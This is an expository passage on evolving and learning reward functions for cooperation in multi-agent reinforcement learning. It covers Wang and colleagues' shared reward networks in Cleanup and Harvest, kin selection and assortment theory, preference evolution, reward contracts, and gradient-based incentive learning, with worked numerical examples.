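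*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to rewards in Capture the Flag, a team game played in a 3D world. A win or loss after five minutes gives an agent little information about which of its thousands of actions helped. Each of 30 agents therefore learned from its own internal reward, which weighted scoreboard events such as capturing a flag. The inner loop trained each agent to maximise this reward, and the outer loop kept the reward weights of agents whose teams won. The trained agents beat strong human players, while a simpler agent trained only on match results learned nothing.

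Teammates in Capture the Flag win or lose together, so reward weights that help an agent also help its team. In Cleanup and Harvest, however, an agent can do well at its group's expense. Wang and colleagues kept the training framework of the Capture the Flag study but changed which agents share a reward function and whose return decides whether that function spreads.

### A reward rule with fourteen numbers

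In Wang and colleagues' design, the intrinsic reward of agent $i$ comes from a small reward network:

$$u_i = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\right).$$

The input $\mathbf{f}_i$ contains five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own always first. The network computes two weighted sums of these numbers, using the ten weights in $\mathbf{W}$, and adds one of the two numbers in $\mathbf{b}$ to each sum. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The intrinsic reward is the sum of the two results, weighted by the two numbers in $\mathbf{v}$.

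Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of input. The backward-looking kind, which they call retrospective, is the same sort of fading total of recent earnings that inequity-averse agents compare, but it fades more slowly:

$$e_j^t = 0.975\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^{E,t}.$$

An apple counts for half its value after about 27 steps and for 8% after 100. An agent that eats one apple every 20 steps has a running total of about 2. In the inequity-averse agents of Demir and colleagues, an apple lost half its value after about six steps. Apples lose value more slowly under the evolved rule, so an agent that stops eating to clean does not immediately have a low total.

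The prospective kind is each agent's estimate of the extrinsic reward it will soon collect. A cleaner that expects to eat soon would therefore look well off even if it has not eaten for a long time.

A calculation with made-up weights shows what the network can express. Five agents have recent earnings of 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the calculation gives the intrinsic reward of the top earner. The first sum is the agent's own earnings minus the average of the others' earnings, and the second is that average minus the agent's own earnings. In this example, $\mathbf{b}$ is zero and $\mathbf{v}$ is (−0.05, −5).

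- The first sum is 6 − 2 = 4, and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
- The second sum is 2 − 6 = −4, and ReLU turns it into 0.
- The intrinsic reward is −0.05 × 4 − 5 × 0 = −0.2.

For the poorest agent, whose co-players average 3.5, the same weights give −5 × 3.5 = −17.5. Both results equal the inequity penalties of Hughes and colleagues for the same earnings, but the penalties differ in the middle of the ranking. The agent with 3 apples is slightly ahead of the others' average of 2.75, so the network gives it a penalty of only 0.01. The inequity aversion formula compares it with each co-player separately and gives it a penalty of 5.06, mostly for trailing the two agents above it. The network cannot reproduce this penalty because its two hidden units cannot make four separate comparisons.

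With other weights, the same network rewards an agent for the others' success. If the first sum is the others' average and $\mathbf{v}$ is (0.1, 0), the leader receives 0.2 and the poorest agent 0.35. The reward network can therefore approximate several hand-written rules, and the outer loop searches among them.

### How policies and reward networks evolve

The shared version of the method keeps 50 policies and a separate population of reward networks. Up to 500 episodes run in parallel, and each goes through the same steps:

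1. The program draws five policies and one reward network at random. All five agents use this reward network for the episode.
2. The agents play for 1,000 steps. At every step, the program updates the inputs for all five players and computes an intrinsic reward for each.
3. Each policy learns by reinforcement learning from the sum of its extrinsic and intrinsic rewards.
4. The program updates the fitness scores. A policy's score depends on the extrinsic return of its own agent, and the reward network's score depends on the total extrinsic return of all five.
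5. Networks with low fitness give way to altered copies of better ones. Copies of reward networks change by adding or subtracting 0.1 from some of their numbers. Copies of policies keep everything that the original policy has learned, and their learning rate and a setting that encourages exploration may move up or down by 20%.

Returns vary with the luck of an episode and the other policies in it, so Wang and colleagues average them over time:

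$$F^{n} = 0.999\,F^{n-1} + 0.001\,R^{n}.$$

Each new return $R^n$ contributes only a thousandth of the fitness score. A network must also take part in 4 million agent steps, or 4,000 episodes for a policy, before the outer loop may replace it. This wait keeps the outer loop from discarding a network after a few unlucky groups.

Evolution is also slow for the same reason. Wang and colleagues examined the evolved rules after 150 million training steps, which is enough time for fewer than 40 generations if the waiting period applies after every replacement. A rule with fourteen numbers may be simple enough to evolve in so few generations, but a large neural network probably would not be.

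The policies are much larger than the reward network. They process an image of the agent's surroundings, keep a memory of earlier steps, and receive the agent's last action and its last extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. Because the intrinsic reward depends on everyone's earnings, it gives an agent some information about how the others are doing even when they are out of view.

The two kinds of selection favor different behavior. If a free-riding agent collects more apples than the agents that clean for it, its policy has a higher fitness than theirs, and the outer loop may copy it. But the copy keeps learning from reward networks selected for the success of whole groups. The method thus combines short-term individual reward with long-term group success.

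Evolving policies and reward networks separately also tests each reward network with a wider range of groups. Fifty policies can form about 2.1 million different groups of five, and a reward network has to work with whichever group it gets. If each reward network were permanently paired with one policy, its fitness might be due to that policy's skill. With separate populations, reward networks compete only with each other.

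### Which versions produced cooperation

Wang and colleagues compared this design with simpler ones. In some conditions, the agents had no reward network and learned from apples and fines alone. In others, each agent had its own reward network, which spread if that agent had a high return. This second setup is close to the Capture the Flag method, except that the network's inputs describe the other players' earnings instead of events in the game.

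The experiments also used two ways of grouping agents. Random matchmaking drew five agents at random. Assortative matchmaking ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks, so cooperators played with each other rather than with defectors. In Cleanup, the ranking counted how many steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, an agent counted as cooperative if its return was below the group's average.

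They reported numbers for the baseline and plotted the other returns:

| Reward network | Matchmaking | Total reward in Cleanup | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | Same as baseline | Same as baseline |
| One per agent, looking back | Random | No better than baseline | Moderately better |
| One per agent, looking back | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
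| Shared, looking back | Random | As high as with assortative matchmaking | As high as with assortative matchmaking |
| Shared, looking ahead | Random | Above baseline, lower and less stable than looking back | Above baseline, lower and less stable than looking back |

In Cleanup, under random matchmaking, agents with individually evolved reward networks did no better than agents without a reward network, even though the individual networks had the same fourteen adjustable parameters as the shared network and received the same information about others' earnings. Wang and colleagues conclude that individual networks tend to evolve selfishly, as evolutionary theory predicts.

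Assortative matchmaking, which groups similar agents, repaired this but had no effect without a reward network. The method also depends on a reliable public measure of cooperation. In Cleanup, the number of steps spent cleaning is a reasonable measure, though someone had to know that cleaning was the cooperative act. The measure in Harvest is cruder, because an agent's low return may result from restraint, clumsiness or fines from other agents.

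With backward-looking inputs and random groups, shared reward networks did as well as assortative matchmaking in both games. They also matched the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, so evolution produced rules about as good as one that researchers had tuned by hand. This second comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues took the inequity-averse result from the earlier paper.

The evolved weights differed between Cleanup and Harvest, so the search adapted the rule to the game. The search has a practical advantage over inequity aversion because nobody had to choose the penalties in advance. Researchers still had to choose the inputs, the network size, the mutation size and the measure of group success.

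### Looking back worked better than looking ahead

Predicted future rewards worked less well as inputs to the reward network than a running total of past rewards, even though predictions seem suited to games where the consequences of an action arrive late. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network using predictions is of little use until the agents have learned to predict their own rewards, whereas the running total is accurate from the first step.

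Limited vision is another possible cause. When Mohamed and colleagues gave predicted future reward to inequity-averse agents that saw only a small window of the map, cooperation collapsed even if the agents knew one another's true rewards. Removing the prediction partly restored cooperation. In their method, an agent applies its own predictions to another agent's view, which may show a part of the map the first agent has never seen. Agents in Wang and colleagues' study predict only their own rewards from their own windows, but they also have to judge the future of the whole map from a small part of it, which may have added to their difficulty.

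Wang and colleagues report that one forward-looking variant did achieve very high returns, but they did not publish its data. In this variant, learning updates could pass between agents through the predictions, so training one agent also adjusted its co-players' networks. This meant the agents no longer learned separately, although they could still act separately afterwards. Wang and colleagues did not pursue the variant because they wanted a method that could plausibly describe how animals or people learn.

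### Sharing, fines and the pace of harvesting

Wang and colleagues also measured equality, the number of fines and sustainability. In Harvest, shared networks with backward-looking inputs produced very high equality, while forward-looking inputs tended to make returns less equal. In Cleanup, equality fluctuated during training and was generally lower than in Harvest, even when groups collected many apples, possibly because some agents can specialise in cleaning while others eat.

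Agents in Harvest fined one another more often when they had individual networks or forward-looking inputs than when they shared a backward-looking network. Fines reduce the group's reward so much that the extra fining accounts for much of the difference in total reward. Fines were much rarer in Cleanup.

The running totals may help explain the peace among agents with a shared backward-looking rule. They include fines as well as apples, so a hit takes 50 points off the target's total and still leaves it one point lower after more than 150 steps. Under the illustrative rule that gives an agent 0.1 times the others' average, if the leader in the earlier example fined one of the others while everyone kept eating at the same pace, the others' average would drop from 2 to −10.5, and the leader's intrinsic reward would be zero for about 70 steps. The leader would lose roughly 22 points of intrinsic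 reward in total, compared with the one point that the game deducts for firing. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Sustainability also improved in Harvest, where agents with reward networks were still collecting apples much later in the episode than agents without them.

### Why an evolved reward might help

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the success of the shared rule. The first is that evolution evaluates behaviour over a longer period than a learning update does. In their set-up, each update covers at most 100 steps of an episode, while the damage from overharvesting can last until the end. The outer loop scores each reward network by the returns of whole episodes, so if overharvesting harms the group later, evolution can favour a rule that makes it less rewarding at the moment an agent does it. Singh and colleagues' thirst penalty served the same purpose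 for a single agent.

The second explanation is that the intrinsic reward lets agents learn from signals that tend to accompany selfish behaviour, such as one player's earnings rising while the others' fall. Agents rewarded only for the apples they collect have no incentive to respond to such signals.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not distinguish between them. They also do not show which part of the shared design accounts for the results. The shared version differs from individual networks under random matchmaking in three ways: all five agents in an episode have the same reward network, the group's total return determines which networks spread, and reward networks evolve separately from policies. Wang and colleagues did not report a version in which each agent kept its own network but the group's return determined that network's fitness. This comparison would have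 shown whether a common network is necessary.

The uncertainty in their results is also hard to judge, because the error bands in their plots show differences among the agents in a population, not between evolutionary runs. A second run might have produced a different reward network and a different result. The gap in Cleanup between a score of 0 and a productive group is probably too large to be chance. Smaller differences are less certain, and so is the match with assortative matchmaking.

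### Limits of the method

The reward network needs every agent's extrinsic reward at every step. Wang and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of these rewards to study how the rule evolves separately from the quality of the information. They suggest replacing the true rewards with noisier signals that agents could observe, comparable to a smile or a frown.

Mohamed and colleagues later removed this assumption for preferences set by hand. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies that prediction to the other agents' observations and actions. In Cleanup, groups using these estimates collected about as much as groups that knew the true rewards, or more. The estimates were still useful when two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others. In Harvest, the best groups that knew the true rewards collected more, partly because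 the large fines dominated what the prediction model learned. An evolved reward network could probably also work from estimates in Cleanup, though the agents would still need to see one another's observations and actions during training.

Agents that share a reward network can also receive different rewards because their earnings differ, but they cannot value the same earnings differently. Wang and colleagues' method therefore could not discover a mixed population like the one that did best in McKee and colleagues' Cleanup experiments. The method also assumes that someone can assign the same reward rule to every agent, which is realistic for a fleet of robots with one owner but not for agents that belong to competing companies.

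The evidence comes from two five-player games, Cleanup and Harvest. The published algorithm can draw each episode from a range of games, but Wang and colleagues analysed separate reward networks for each game. They did not report whether a network from one game works in the other, in a larger group or on a different map. Singh and colleagues had set a stricter test, defining a good reward function by its average performance over many environments.

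The experiments also did not introduce newcomers. An agent meets many partners during training, but all of them come from the same population and learn from reward networks drawn from the same pool. The experiments therefore do not show what return a cooperative group would get if a selfish outsider joined it, or what return a trained agent would get among strangers.

### What has followed

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or direct extension of these experiments, or released code for them, so the central result, that a shared evolved rule succeeds where individual ones fail, still rests on the original study. Du and colleagues' review places the paper among methods that change game rewards through social preferences, beside later work on social value orientation and gifts between agents.

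Other researchers have taken up kin selection, which Wang and colleagues proposed as a next step. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), each agent carries a string of simulated genes. Its reward includes the other agents' rewards, weighted by the proportion of genes it shares with them. Agents with the genes 1111 and 1110 share three of four, so each gives the other's reward a weight of 0.75. In the paper's example, this weighting turns a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, into a game in which each does better by cooperating.

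The same rule would encourage giving in the five-player public goods game even among distant relatives. Giving a token lowers the giver's payoff by 0.4 and raises each of the other four players' payoffs by 0.6. If the giver shares a fraction $s$ of its genes with each of them, giving changes its reward by $-0.4 + 2.4s$, which is positive once $s$ exceeds one sixth. The researchers write this reward formula and the genes determine how much each agent benefits from another's success, whereas in Wang and colleagues' method the formula's weights evolve.

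Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, evolved behaviour directly, without a reward function. Their simulated parents came to feed their infants in environments where infants had difficulty surviving alone. This depended on parents recognising their offspring and on relatives staying close together. The study supports the view that evolution can produce altruism when the benefits go to the right individuals, but it does not test a shared reward rule.

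Automated reward design has moved towards language models. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes systems in which a language model writes a reward function as computer code, trains agents with it, examines the results and revises the code. The language model replaces mutation in the outer loop, and it can propose new formulas, whereas mutation only adjusts numbers. In earlier systems, the model had to infer from training results which incentive had caused a failure. The 2026 paper also gives it measurements of which actions the current reward favours and how credit for cooperation is distributed. Its experiments use agents that work together on a common task, so they do not show whether the approach would work in Cleanup or Harvest.

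## What keeps selfish rewards from taking over

In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, individual reward networks stayed selfish when groups formed at random, while shared networks came to support cooperation. Evolutionary biologists have a general account of when selection removes or preserves behavior that helps others but reduces the helper's own fitness. It applies to reward rules as well as genes, because an outer loop also copies the rules that score well.

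### When cooperators meet cooperators

Suppose everyone in a large population carries one of two reward rules. One rule makes its carrier contribute a token in the five-player public goods game, and the other makes it free-ride. Groups form at random, and each rule spreads according to the average payoff of its carriers.

Contributors and free-riders then meet the same number of contributors on average, so they receive the same amount from others. Contributing their own token leaves contributors 0.4 worse off than free-riders, however common contributors are, so their rule dies out. The population ends up earning 1 per player instead of 3. In a small population the gap between contributors and free-riders is slightly wider, about 0.45 with 50 agents, because a contributor cannot be its own co-player and so meets fewer contributors than a free-rider does.

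The outcome can change if contributors tend to end up together. Take ten players in two groups:

| | Contributors | Each contributor earns | Free-riders | Each free-rider earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 4 | 2.4 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Second group | 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Both groups | 5 | 2.04 on average | 5 | 1.96 on average | 2.0 |

In each group, contributors earn 1 less than free-riders. Across both groups, contributors earn 0.08 more on average, because most of them are in the productive group and most free-riders are in the poor one.

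Assortment, $a$, measures how uneven this mixing is. It is the chance that a contributor's co-player contributes, minus the chance that a free-rider's co-player does. Four of the five contributors each have three contributors among their four co-players, and the fifth has none, so the first chance averages 0.6. One free-rider has only contributors as co-players, and the other four each have one contributor among their four, so the second chance averages 0.4. Assortment is therefore 0.2.

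A player has four co-players, and each one that contributes adds 0.6 to the player's payoff. Contributors therefore receive $4 \times 0.6 \times a = 2.4a$ more from others than free-riders do. Their overall advantage is

$$2.4a - 0.4,$$

which is positive when $a > 1/6$. At 0.2 it equals the 0.08 in the table. For $n$ players and a multiplication factor $r$, the condition is

$$a > \frac{n-r}{r(n-1)}.$$

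With a factor of 3, the threshold rises from 1/6 in groups of five to about 0.26 in groups of ten, and approaches 1/3 in very large groups. Some models give contributors no share of what they contribute, so helping lowers their own payoff even more. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model of temporarily formed random groups*, call this strong altruism and note that it too requires positive assortment.

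The advantage lasts only if groups keep forming in this way. If players leave copies in proportion to their payoffs, the overall share of contributors rises from 50% to 51%, but the share within each group falls, from 80% to 74% in the first and from 20% to 9% in the second. If the two groups never mixed again, free-riders would eventually take over both.

### Hamilton's rule and the Price equation

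The biologist William Hamilton published the best-known version of this condition in 1964. Helping spreads when its cost to the helper is less than the benefit to the recipient multiplied by their relatedness. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines relatedness as the probability that a gene variant in the helper and its counterpart in the recipient are copies from a common ancestor. In the five-player game, helping costs 0.4 and gives the others a total benefit of 2.4, so relatedness must again exceed 1/6 for helping to spread.

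The thresholds agree because family ties are one source of assortment. A carrier of a rare gene is much more likely to find that gene in a sibling than in a stranger. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* treats relatedness as a statistical measure of how much more alike interacting individuals are than they would be if they interacted at random.

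In *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argue that the basic requirement is for carriers of a cooperative gene to receive more help, whether from relatives or anyone else. They separate the effect of an individual's own behaviour from the effect of its "interaction environment". In the two-group example, contributors lose 0.4 through their own behaviour but receive 1.44 from others, while free-riders receive 0.96.

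The Price equation, which George Price derived while reworking Hamilton's results, splits the change into two parts. Let $z$ be 1 for a contributor and 0 for a free-rider, let $w$ be a player's payoff, and let $Z_g$ and $W_g$ be the averages of each in group $g$. If copies behave like their originals and groups are of equal size,

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(W_g, Z_g) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_g(w,z)\big].$$

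The first term is positive when groups with more contributors earn more. The second is negative when contributors earn less than others in their own group. In the example, the terms are 0.18 and −0.16, which sum to 0.02. Dividing by the average payoff of 2 gives 0.01, which is the rise from 50% to 51%.

Biologists disagree about whether to call this group selection. Supporters, who also call it multi-level selection, divide the equation into competition between groups, which favours contributors, and competition within groups, which works against them. Critics prefer to add up the effects on individuals and their relatives. Both methods predict the same direction of change in a linear public goods game, so the dispute in this example is about how to describe that change.

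Group selectionists and their critics also define altruism differently. With a multiplication factor of 6, a contributor would get back 1.2 tokens for each token it put in, a net gain of 0.2, while each of its co-players would gain 1.2. Some group selectionists would call this altruism because the contributor gains less than its co-players, but critics would not, because the contributor doesn't lose anything by contributing.

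The forecast also depends on linearity. Cleanup has a critical waste level, so the value of cleaning depends on how much others clean. A fixed cost and benefit cannot capture this, so a threshold like 1/6 is only a rough guide in Cleanup.

### One reward rule for the whole group

Giving all five agents in a group the same reward network raises the assortment between reward rules to 1. Reward rules then cannot compete within a group, so the second term of the Price equation is zero for them and they compete only between groups. In the five-player game, a group earns 15 if its rule makes everyone contribute and 5 if its rule makes everyone free-ride.

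In theory, scoring rules by the group's return could work even if each agent had its own rule. A rule that made its agent contribute would raise its own score by 2, the amount the agent's token adds to the group's total. A shared rule that made all five agents contribute would raise the score by 10. The outer loop would have more trouble detecting the smaller gain, because the score would also depend on the other four agents' rules. Wang and colleagues did not test individual networks with a group score, but this reasoning suggests that the combination would also favour cooperation, though more slowly than a shared network.

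The policies still compete as individuals. Wang and colleagues note that their method differs from standard multi-level selection because policies constantly switch between reward networks. They compare the networks to plasmids, pieces of DNA that bacteria can pick up from their surroundings and that sometimes make the bacteria cooperate. They also compare the networks to cultural norms, which can spread because groups that hold them do well, regardless of how individual members fare.

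Their other successful method, assortative matchmaking, raises assortment by choosing who plays with whom. They call it a "Greenbeard" strategy, after a thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. The strategy fails if selfish individuals can also grow the beard. Because the matchmaker in Cleanup ranked agents only by their last episode, an agent could clean in one episode, join a group of cooperators in the next, and free-ride on them.

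Now suppose every agent contributes and earns 3, and an agent with a selfish rule replaces one of them. The selfish agent earns 3.4, its four co-players drop to 2.4 each, and the group's total falls from 15 to 13. If the outer loop scores rules by individual return, the selfish rule spreads, because 3.4 is more than the 3 that agents in other groups earn. If it scores them by group return, the selfish rule loses, because other groups still total 15.

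The protection therefore comes from the scoring, which the experimenter controls. It does not cover an agent whose developer scores it on its own return. The other agents in Cleanup or Harvest might learn to fine such an agent by shooting it, but the shooter loses a point with each shot. Every agent would prefer that another did the fining, so enforcement is itself a public good.

### Preferences that others cannot see

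Economists have studied the same problem as the evolution of preferences. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, credit Güth and Yaari with pioneering this approach in 1992. In this approach, people act on their preferences, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Preferences correspond to the reward an agent learns from, and material payoffs correspond to extrinsic reward.

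Whether selfish rewards take over depends partly on whether players know one another's preferences. If they do, a preference can benefit the player who holds it by changing how others behave. For example, a firm can earn more when its rivals know that its manager's contract rewards sales as well as profits, because the rivals expect the firm to produce a lot and so cut their own output.

Letting players see each other's preferences does not necessarily lead to kindness. In *Public goods games, altruism, and evolution*, Alger (2010) found that random matching favours spite, a preference for harming the partner, when pairs play a one-shot public goods game. Even pure selfishness needs some assortment to be stable in this game. A likely reason is that when one player is known to give little, the partner gives more to make up for it.

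Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed that purely selfish preferences take over when preferences are hidden and matching is random. A hidden preference cannot influence how others treat its carrier, and random matching gives the carrier no better partners. The preference therefore affects the carrier's payoff only through the carrier's own choices, and a preference for contributing lowers that payoff by 0.4 in the five-player game.

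Alger and Weibull kept preferences hidden but allowed assortment. They considered players who partly want a high payoff for themselves and partly want to do what would be best if everyone did it. If a player chooses $x$, its partner chooses $y$, and $\pi$ is the material payoff, such a player maximises

$$u_\kappa(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x).$$

The weight $\kappa$ is the player's degree of morality. A player with $\kappa = 0$ is selfish, while a player with $\kappa = 1$ considers only what it would earn if its partner made the same choice.

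Their main result is that evolution favours a degree of morality equal to the assortment, $\sigma$, that a rare newcomer experiences. A newcomer who plays $y$ in a population that plays $x$ meets its own kind with probability $\sigma$, so on average it earns

$$(1-\sigma)\,\pi(y,x) + \sigma\,\pi(y,y).$$

Players with $\kappa = \sigma$ choose whatever maximises this amount. If their best choice is unique, a newcomer who behaves differently earns less. Preferences that lead to any other behaviour can be invaded if the existing population has only one stable way to behave and newcomers committed to any given behaviour can appear.

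The proof covers only pairs, but the same formula gives the familiar threshold in the five-player game. Contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.4, while having everyone contribute instead of keep raises it by 2. A partly moral player contributes when $-0.4(1-\kappa) + 2\kappa$ is positive, which requires $\kappa > 1/6$.

A little assortment may not change how players behave. In one prisoner's dilemma that Alger and Weibull examined, mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 3, while a lone defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. Selfish players survive in this game if assortment is below 1/4, because the degree of morality that evolution favours still leads to defection. Players always cooperate only if their degree of morality is at least 2/3. For siblings, whose assortment is 1/2, the stable behaviour is to cooperate some of the time.

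Peysakhovich and Lerer gave their prosocial agents a different kind of preference, a weight on the partner's payoff. For the public goods game with visible preferences, Alger found that the stable weight is always smaller than the assortment, so a designer cannot set the two equal and expect the weight to survive.

These results also depend on which strategies the models allow. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that some models require every player to choose its best response given its preferences and beliefs. If players can commit to a fixed action instead, caring about others is no longer the only stable outcome. Some models also leave out the "secret handshake", a signal that lets cooperative newcomers recognise each other. They can then cooperate with each other, defect against everyone else, and so invade a selfish population. Like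 the green beard, the signal stops working once selfish players learn to copy it.

### Rewards for helping relatives

Assortment can arise without a mechanism that deliberately pairs similar agents if offspring stay near their parents. Taylor-Davies and colleagues simulated up to 2,500 agents on a 100-by-100 grid of plants. Each agent had a fixed neural network, and its offspring inherited a slightly altered copy. Agents could eat, move, reproduce, or give a neighbour the energy of one plant. They died when they ran out of energy and could reproduce when they had enough, with no separate fitness score.

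The researchers reduced the energy infants got from food or made infants' attempts to eat or move fail more often. They ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps at each setting and estimated the benefit of feeding from how much longer fed infants lived. Parents and offspring were almost genetically identical, so Hamilton's rule predicted that parents would feed infants whenever the infant gained more than the parent lost.

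Agents fed others more, and favoured their own offspring more strongly, when feeding brought a larger benefit, but the relationship was loose. Across all simulations, the estimated benefit explained about a quarter of the variation in feeding (on a logarithmic scale) and about an eighth of the variation in how strongly agents favoured their offspring.

Two further experiments examined the source of the assortment. In one, agents could no longer tell which infants were their own, and in the other, infants were born at random places on the map. Both changes weakened the link between benefit and feeding, but scattering the infants weakened it more, so staying close to relatives mattered more for this kind of helping than recognising them.

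*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* assumes kinship between agents and builds it into their rewards through shared genes. The experiment used 64 Q-learning agents, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes. Every agent played a prisoner's dilemma with every other and could learn a separate response to each opponent. With ordinary rewards, all of them defected, but with the gene-based reward, agents cooperated when the share of genes they had in common exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. If helping costs half of what it gives the other agent, two agents need to share at least four of the six genes to cooperate.

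In a second test, agents had to treat all opponents alike. There were eight communities of eight agents. Each community had its own genotype, and each agent had nine connections on average. Agents cooperated more when more of their connections were within their community and when helping brought a larger benefit relative to its cost.

These experiments show that the reward produces cooperation, but not that it would survive selection. The formula was fixed, so no agent could inherit a selfish version. The formula also counts shared genes in absolute terms, whereas relatedness as a measure of assortment compares them with the population average. Two random agents in the first test share half their genes on average, so each gives the other's payoff a weight of about 0.5, even though random pairing produces no assortment. In the five-player game, that weight would make an agent contribute among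 strangers, and a mutation that removed it would raise the agent's own payoff by 0.4.

The paper proposes a richer test in Neural MMO, a simulated world where agents gather food and water, fight and reproduce. One possible reward gives an agent a point per step for each living agent, weighted by the share of genes they have in common. The researchers expect alliances that do not divide the population into fixed teams. For example, an agent that shares 60% of its genes with each of two others might cooperate with both, even if those two share only 20% and fight each other.

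### Contracts instead of selection

Selfish agents can also cooperate if they agree to change the payoffs. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a contract stage before the game. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents based on their actions and the state of the game. The rule applies if every agent accepts it; otherwise, they play the original game. The transfers always add up to zero, and agents can still choose any action.

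In the public goods experiments, a contract fined each agent in proportion to what it kept and divided the fine among the others. In the five-player game with a multiplication factor of 3, an agent gains 0.4 by keeping a token instead of contributing it, so any fine above 0.4 per token makes contributing better. With a fine of 0.5, a lone free-rider earns 2.9 instead of the 3 it would earn by contributing. All five agents have reason to sign because the contract raises each agent's earnings from 1 to 3.

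The fine that is enough for a learner may be too small to stop a selfish rule from spreading by imitation within the group. The lone free-rider still earns 2.9 while each contributor earns 2.525, so an outer loop that copied the group's highest earner would copy the free-rider. Contributors earn more than the free-rider only if the fine exceeds 0.8.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that contracts can lead selfish agents to the highest possible total reward in any game where every agent can see the full state. The proof assumes a wide enough choice of contracts and a single proposer. Its strict definition of equilibrium requires that no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onward, which rules out empty threats.

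The other agents accept a contract only if it leaves them at least as well off as refusing. The proposer keeps the rest of the total reward, so it does best by making that total as large as possible. In the five-player game, each of the other four would earn 1 without a contract. The proposer can charge each of them 2 for signing, which still leaves them with 1 each and gives the proposer 11 of the total 15.

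This is efficient but very unequal. A designer can limit transfers to make the split fairer, but this may lower the total. Letting several agents make proposals does not reliably help, because one agent may steer the game to improve its position before another proposes, and the total can fall.

The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, agents could agree to transfer up to 0.2 in reward for each piece of waste removed. In Harvest, an agent that ate an apple with fewer than four others nearby had to give up to 10 in reward to the rest of the group. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had trouble finding good contracts in the larger Cleanup groups because they could not judge a contract before learning how to behave under it.

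The researchers therefore split training into two stages. Agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts, then kept those policies fixed while learning which contracts to propose and accept. In Cleanup and Harvest, groups trained this way earned more than separately trained selfish agents, except in two-agent Harvest, where the agents had enough room to stay out of each other's way. The groups also generally did at least as well as a single controller trained to choose everyone's actions. In the simpler public goods game, the two-stage method did worse than the single controller, but ordinary learning with contracts did at least as well as the controller.

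The designers based the contracts on payments for removing waste and for eating isolated apples because they already understood the two games. They propose learning which features of a game a contract should use, but have not tested this.

The method also assumes perfect enforcement. An agent cannot break a contract because the program changes its reward directly. Agents belonging to different companies would need someone to observe their actions and collect the payments. They would also need the rule that one refusal cancels the contract for everyone. If a contract bound only those who signed, a selfish agent could refuse to sign, let the other four sign and contribute, and earn 3.4.

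## Learning rewards by following gradients

Evolutionary methods change a reward function at random and then measure how well groups do with it. A faster method is possible when the agents learn in small steps that a program can calculate. The program works out how a slight change in the reward would alter what the agents learn next, and how that would alter the outcome. It then changes the reward in the direction that improves the outcome.

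### Two levels and a chain rule

Let $\theta_j$ stand for the numbers in agent $j$'s policy network and $\eta$ for the numbers that determine the extra rewards, or payments. In the inner loop, each agent takes a step that increases its own expected return, payments included:

$$\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_j} J_j(\theta,\eta).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\hat\theta_j$ is the updated policy. The outer loop looks for the $\eta$ that gives the highest extrinsic return $J^{\text{out}}$ under the updated policies. $J^{\text{out}}$ can be the return of a single agent that pays the others, or the total for the group. Payments do not count towards it, so $\eta$ affects it only through what the agents learn. The chain rule splits this effect in two:

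$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{out}} = \sum_j \left(\nabla_\eta \hat\theta_j\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J^{\text{out}}.$$

The first factor is how agent $j$'s next policy changes when the payments change slightly. The second is how the outcome changes when agent $j$'s policy changes slightly.

Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this problem badly. If paying is just another action, an agent gains nothing from it in the episode where it pays. The benefit comes many episodes later, once the recipient has learned to behave differently, and nothing in those later rewards connects them to the payment.

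### A prisoner's dilemma worked through

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, solved the two-level problem exactly for a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

Player 1 pays player 2 an amount $\eta_C$ for cooperating and $\eta_D$ for defecting. Without payments, player 2 gains 1 point by defecting, whatever player 1 does. If each game lasts one round, a learning step therefore changes player 2's probability of cooperating by

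$$\alpha\,(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1).$$

Player 1 gains 2 points when player 2 switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever player 1 does. With $\alpha = 0.1$, raising $\eta_C$ by 1 increases player 2's probability of cooperating after its next step by 0.1, which gains player 1 an average of 0.2 points. The gradient is 0.2 for $\eta_C$ and −0.2 for $\eta_D$. With an outer step size of 1, the payment $\eta_C$ rises by 0.2 and the payment $\eta_D$ falls by 0.2 after every policy update, where a negative payment is a fine.

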